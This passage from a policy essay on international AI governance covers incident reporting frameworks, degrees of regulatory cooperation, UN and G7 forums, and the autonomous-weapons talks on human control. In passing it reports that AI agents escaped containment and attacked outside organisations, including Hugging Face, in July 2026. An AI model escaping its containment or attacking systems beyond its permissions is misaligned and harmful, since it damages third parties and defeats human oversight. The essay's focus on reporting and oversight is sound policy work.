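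In US aviation, pilots and other staff can confidentially report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI safety institute could collect reports of near misses on similar terms, and serious incidents could go to a regulator.

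Removing names from incident reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an anonymous account of an unusual attack could easily identify one of them. Developers would instead need a legal limit on how authorities could use the report. Authorities should still be able to act on the failure if they learn of it another way. Otherwise, a company could report it simply to avoid a penalty.

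Governments have other ways to encourage companies to report candidly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting a company file a short notice while it is dealing with an incident and give the details later. They also warn against duties that depend on a company's own risk assessment unless the law sets a minimum standard for it, because the company could avoid reporting by assessing less. Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to make firms publish, rather than keep confidential, records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. That would help outside researchers, but the records could also show attackers how to repeat the attack, so a government should see them first.

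*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, finds that researchers generally favour incident reporting but disagree about its design. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. California and New York already let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But a rejected job applicant can't use that channel to report a discriminatory hiring tool, because the definition of such an incident covers only frontier models and is limited to catastrophic harm, physical harm or deception of the developer.

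### What governments would need to share

A foreign government can use an incident report only if it receives the report and can understand it. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD proposes 29 fields that countries could use alongside their own rules. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who submitted the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The severity scale runs from hazard to disaster, so countries can use the same form to report near misses.

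| Information | OECD framework | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Date | Optional | Mandatory |
| Country | Optional | Not listed |
| System and version | Optional | Not listed |
| Severity | Mandatory | Reasons the event qualifies |
| Type of harm | Mandatory | Not listed |
| Internal use of the model | No separate field | Mandatory |
| Action taken | Optional | Not listed |

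Keeping most fields optional makes it easier for people with little information to report, such as a job applicant who doesn't know which tool an employer uses. But governments that exchange reports from developers should require the date, the country, and the system's name and version. Without these, a database could count one event several times. The OECD's monitor has a second entry for the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), so anyone counting entries would find two attacks. A regulator also needs the version to know whether companies in its country are running the same model.

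The OECD form's field for autonomy uses the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". These terms give only a person's position in the process, so the description should also cover what that person could see and change.

Confidentiality rules also determine who can receive a report. In the EU, a national authority that learns of a serious incident under Article 73 must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission can then share the information with foreign regulators under the confidentiality agreements that Article 78 allows. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", is broader and might include them. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws.

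Both states will publish annual summaries of anonymised and aggregated information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services, and New York's is due a year later. The summaries could show foreign governments how common incidents are, but would come far too late to help them stop an attack.

New York requires each large developer to name a main contact and two substitutes who can answer questions from the state and other government bodies. Governments could do the same for each other by each naming one office that receives reports at any hour and knows which regulator should see them. That office would matter most when an AI agent attacks computers in another country, because the developer's regulator may know about the agent before the victim does.

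California and New York can also each designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, which could reduce duplicate reports. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule meets the state's reporting duty by following it. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it files the report federally. Governments could make a similar arrangement across borders without adopting the same definition of a serious incident. A developer would send one report to its home regulator and copies to the others, which could each decide whether their own laws required more.

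## What exchange between governments can achieve

Governments that send each other incident reports can still disagree about what counts as a serious incident. They could cooperate more loosely, by meeting once a year to describe what went wrong, or much more closely, by adopting a single law. How closely they should cooperate depends on which tasks each government is willing to leave to the others.

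### Five degrees of cooperation

Suppose a Korean official receives a British file on the invented hiring tool. What the official can do with it depends on how far the two countries cooperate:

- **Sharing experience:** governments tell each other what they tried and what happened. The official learns that British employers often mistake automated rejections for human ones, and can look for the same mistake in South Korea.
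- **Common vocabulary:** governments agree on what certain terms mean, or at least record how their meanings differ. The official knows that "human involvement" in the file refers to individual decisions and not to supervision of the system.
- **Compatible evidence:** governments ask for records and test results in a form that others can use. The official takes the British test results and judges them by Korean law.
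- **Mutual recognition:** each government accepts the other's tests, audits or certificates as sufficient. The official accepts the British certificate without judging the results again.
- **Identical rules:** both countries impose the same duties in the same words.

One way to distinguish these is by which tasks the official can skip. Shared experience may show the official where to look, but it doesn't remove any task. A common vocabulary prevents mistakes in reading the file. Compatible evidence lets the official skip repeating the test, and mutual recognition lets them skip assessing the results as well. Identical rules mainly save work for the Canadian company, which then has only one law to learn. The Korean authority could still insist on its own tests.

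Countries don't have to go through these degrees in order. Mutual recognition does not require identical rules, as the Korean checks on medical devices showed. Courts in different countries can also come to interpret identical rules differently. After leaving the EU, the UK kept almost the same wording as the GDPR's Article 22 until February 2026. But the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 did not bind British courts, so for about two years they could interpret that wording differently from courts in the EU.

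California and New York define a critical safety incident the same way but set different reporting deadlines. The two states coordinated on defining AI incidents, according to a discussion that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The case for continuing exchange, and the objections

The argument for exchange as a permanent activity, and not a single conference or report, has four premises:

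1. AI systems cross borders, so a government often needs facts that people in another country hold.
2. Laws use the same words for different duties, so officials can easily misread those facts.
3. Open terms such as "meaningful" and "effective" get much of their meaning from practice, so reading the foreign statute is not enough.
4. Practice changes quickly, so any comparison soon goes out of date.

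Governments should therefore keep telling each other how they apply their safeguards.

A government can sometimes regulate a foreign product without help from foreign officials by requiring anyone who sells it in its market to hand over the documents, as the EU does. For the hiring tool, this is a good objection to the need for exchange between governments, since regulators in three countries could each question the Canadian company. It is less convincing for a country with a small market. If Costa Rica, with about five million people, demanded special tests of a frontier model, the developer might not sell the model there. The objection also fails when a system causes harm in a country where nobody sold it. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked in July had not bought those agents, and their governments could not have made better containment a condition of market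 access.

When two countries' laws use the same word for different duties, their legislators may have wanted the duties to differ. If British and Korean regulators agreed that "supervision" meant reading individual files, they would remove, without a vote, a duty that South Korea's parliament had enacted. Respect for national choice is therefore a strong argument against identical rules. It also has some force against mutual recognition, because a country that accepts a foreign certificate also accepts a foreign official's judgement. It hardly applies to an accurate description of the difference. But descriptions aren't entirely neutral, since countries with large ministries will write most of the glossary and decide which terms to include.

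Foreign practice can be useful evidence for a regulator without being an authority. The questions the Dutch regulator asks about queues and screen design can help a British one notice why a reviewer has no influence, even though neither has to follow the other's conclusions. But a country's own judges and legislators, not foreign regulators, should decide what its law means. A British judge who interprets "meaningful human involvement" is interpreting an Act of the UK Parliament, and what Dutch companies do has no authority there. Common practice can also be bad. If most recruiters only glance at red marks, a regulator who took common practice as the standard would accept a glance as sufficient.

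**Rapid change.** If practice changes quickly, what officials learn from each other will also be out of date soon. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the length of software tasks agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, as Tanner and colleagues report. Over the ten months between the UN Dialogue's sessions in July 2026 and May 2027, that would be growth by a factor of

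2^(10/7) ≈ 2.7 to 2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7.

By the time officials meet in New York, the guidance they compared in Geneva may therefore describe a kind of agent that few companies still use. This is a reason for governments to date what they share and to keep regulators in contact between meetings. Exchange is still useful because some facts change slowly, such as how long a person needs to read a job application.

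Another objection accepts all four premises but warns that if officials talk constantly, they may all settle on the same rule before anyone knows whether it is good. Under regulatory competition, governments try different rules, and companies and other governments see which ones work. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, count such "natural experiments" among the advantages of having many separate efforts.

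Now that the UK allows more automated rejections of job applicants than the EU, researchers could compare in a few years how many good applicants are wrongly rejected under each set of rules. But they could do this only if both places recorded these errors in a similar way. If the UK counted complaints and the EU counted fines, researchers could not compare the results. Regulatory competition is a good reason not to adopt identical rules early, but governments can learn from it only if they collect compatible evidence.

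Competition for AI developers can also reward the government that requires the least of them. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom. An applicant rejected by an AI tool has no say in which country's rules shaped it, because the developer chooses where to settle. Unless other countries share evidence of the tools' errors, a government that relaxes its rules will see the new jobs but not the harm its companies' tools have done to people abroad.

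### What the forums have produced

| Forum | Main product so far | Closest degree of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary of the discussions | Sharing experience |
| UN scientific panel | A first report on the evidence | Sharing experience |
| G7 and OECD | A reporting framework for companies; definitions and a common form for incidents | Common vocabulary, with some compatible evidence |
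| Council of Europe | A convention that binds the states that join | Identical rules, but in very general terms |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement | None yet |
| Body proposed in September 2026 | A joint call by 26 countries | None yet |

The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership, since all 193 UN member states can take part. Before the Geneva session, the organisers spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. These priorities conflict less than they appear to, because a government may need capacity before it can use foreign evidence about safety. A ministry gains little from receiving a test report if nobody there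 can interpret it.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging convergence found by the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. These are that AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects; that countries have very unequal infrastructure and skills; that governments and others must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout a system's life; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

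Few governments would dispute any of this, but it would not help an official interpret a foreign law. That is a fair result for a first meeting of so many countries, though they may not meet many more times. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York, while the scientific panel has three years.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. The panel made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its work, but it plans a brief on how effective different governance instruments are. If the brief covered human oversight, it could give governments a common account of when reviewers catch errors, even if those governments disagreed on what the law should require.

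The G7 and OECD have produced more usable documents, but G7 leaders have not always given them attention. At Évian in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima reporting framework, although the OECD had launched a new version of it only weeks before. Officials can continue such work without their leaders, but may find it harder to persuade more companies to take part.

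The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding agreement in the table, but its wording on oversight is very open. It shows that governments bound by the same text do not always cooperate more closely in practice than governments that use the same well-made voluntary form.

China wants a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about optics than clear commitments. Their view is hard to weigh because they spoke anonymously, and the organisation is too new to judge by its results.

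A smaller Chinese initiative may be more relevant to safeguards. In July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Governments could get compatible evidence from China, whose models many other countries use, by comparing the initiative's methods with those of the international network of testing institutes.

### The September proposal and the American response

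In September 2026, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing of frontier models, shared incident reporting, and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). One count put the number of countries at 21 on 22 September (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026), and another put it at 26 three days later (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026). The United States and China did not join.

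The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that, of the two absent countries, the US sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The US still seems willing to share experience and test methods, as long as no international body can tell American companies what to do. It belongs to the network of testing institutes, and in June it and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. At the Geneva Dialogue, a White House adviser emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

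At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He made a similar appeal for rules on autonomous weapons, which governments have been trying to agree on for much longer.

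### "Meaningful human control" at the weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Much of the debate has been about what people must still do, so the talks have long tested whether governments can settle the meaning of a phrase through exchange.

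Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ask for "meaningful human control". The US Defense Department's 2023 directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that someone can change or stop what the weapon does, while a commander might exercise "judgment" entirely before launch.

The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to combine these ideas. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited the use of weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer framed this as a prohibition. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to ensure compliance with international law, and listed measures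 that states "should" take to provide it.

The measures are much more informative than the phrase. They include a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They also include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. In addition, either people must be able to deactivate it in time or it must have a mechanism such as self-destruction. These measures resemble the permission limits on an AI agent that pays suppliers.

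Suppose an officer launches a drone that may destroy up to three tanks within two hours in a ten-by-ten-kilometre area. The officer is "on the loop", able to call the drone back but not approving each strike. Someone who thinks meaningful control requires a person to approve every attack would say that the drone fails. It could well pass under the December draft, which appears to accept a human on the loop, because the officer has limited the target, time, area and number of attacks.

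The choice of target can matter as much as the degree of control. In a working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers would not qualify, because it might be back in civilian use by the time a drone strikes. The ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A drone told to look for soldiers instead of tanks would be unacceptable to the ICRC no matter how well an officer controlled it.

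### What the governments agreed

On 4 September 2026, the group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In October 2025, Liu had thought the group might not reach consensus on the outstanding issues (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

To reach agreement, the chair had to remove some contested text, including a paragraph in the December draft that would have had states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left the matter to possible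 future negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down".

Still, the experts settled some questions, including whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should depend on its purpose. In another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the group had considered this and decided to look at what a weapon can do. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classifies high-risk systems mainly by intended purpose. An official who works on both subjects would need to know this difference, because under the group's approach a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the definition by describing its purpose differently.

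The agreement on human control is less firm. According to the chair, the report requires human control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. But on the day the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not regard these references as a new legal standard or as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon. A few days later, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against a "myriad of national approaches".

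These governments had all joined the consensus on the text, but they disagreed about what it required of them. Under Russia's approach, an army could decide for itself whether the officer with the drone had enough control. If Austria and Russia both reported that they ensured human control, another government would learn as little from those reports as from an employer's handbook that says "a human checks the result".

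The convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from countries including the US and Russia stopped the proposal. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

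On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether to recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states were content to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities".

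The talks produced a definition and a list of measures that did not exist in 2014, and any future treaty could use them. But more exchange would probably not have produced a treaty this year, because the governments that blocked it understood the proposal and did not want it. A government can also use talks to avoid a decision by saying that the experts have not finished. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining issues.

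Regulators of civilian AI have some advantages over the weapons negotiators. Two of them can compare their rules without consulting 126 other countries, and neither is likely to see a hiring tool as vital to its survival. But the weapons negotiators all accept that international humanitarian law applies, so they can test a proposed phrase against shared principles, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. South Korea, California and the EU share no comparable body of law on job applications, which makes their regulators' task harder in this respect.

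### One central body or many forums?

Guterres and several founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, have called for a body for advanced AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A single body could require the same tests from every developer, receive all incident reports, and give small countries access to experts they could not afford to hire. Governments would also know whom to call when an AI agent attacks from abroad.

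Kerry and colleagues argue against such a body. They consider it too early to consolidate AI governance and prefer a network in which many organisations and groups of countries work on different problems. If one forum stalls, others can continue, and countries that trust each other can cooperate closely without waiting for everyone else. They compare this to the internet, which works without a central governing body because several organisations maintain its standards and protocols. They admit that the internet also spread harmful information and needed security added later.

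Kerry and colleagues also point out that nuclear energy, unlike AI, was never a general-purpose technology. An inspector can measure how much uranium a plant holds, but inspecting a language model reveals little about whether an employer in Seoul gives its recruiters enough time. A central inspectorate is therefore poorly suited to checking human oversight. It makes more sense for frontier models, which only a few companies train, in large data centres that are hard to hide. The attacks in July 2026, more than a year after they wrote, also strengthened the case for some central reporting.

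A central body would be much weaker without the US and China. The UN panel reports that the two countries together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If neither joined, the body's members could still refuse to let companies sell untested models in their markets, as the EU can, but they could not send inspectors into most of the data centres that train those models.

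Taking part in networks also requires staff time, which small governments find hardest to spare. On 7 July 2026, the UN Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society were all meeting in Geneva. The conference in Shanghai began ten days later. A ministry with two AI specialists could not have followed all four events, while a large one could have sent a team to each. The countries with the most staff can therefore end up doing the detailed work, even in a network that is formally open to everyone.

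Governments could combine the two by giving a central body only the tasks that need everyone. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN should coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. Others doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. The central body could realistically start by keeping the list of national contacts for incident reports, because a government can join the list without accepting anyone else's rules.

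The UN could also keep a public register in which each government explained what its own safeguards require. The weapons talks suggest this might work better than negotiating a common definition. A foreign official learns more from Türkiye's statement of how it understood "control" than from the wording that everyone accepted, and Türkiye needed nobody's consent to make that statement. Governments wouldn't have to agree on the register's content either, since each would write its own entry.

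Some governments would describe their rules more favourably than they deserve. To make that harder, all of them could answer questions in the register about the same cases, such as the recruiter who reads 50 of 2,000 applications or the agent that pays small invoices without approval. Each government would have to state whether the arrangement met its law, under which provision, and what records an inspector would ask to see. It could add new answers after a court ruling or a change in guidance, and keep the old ones with their dates.
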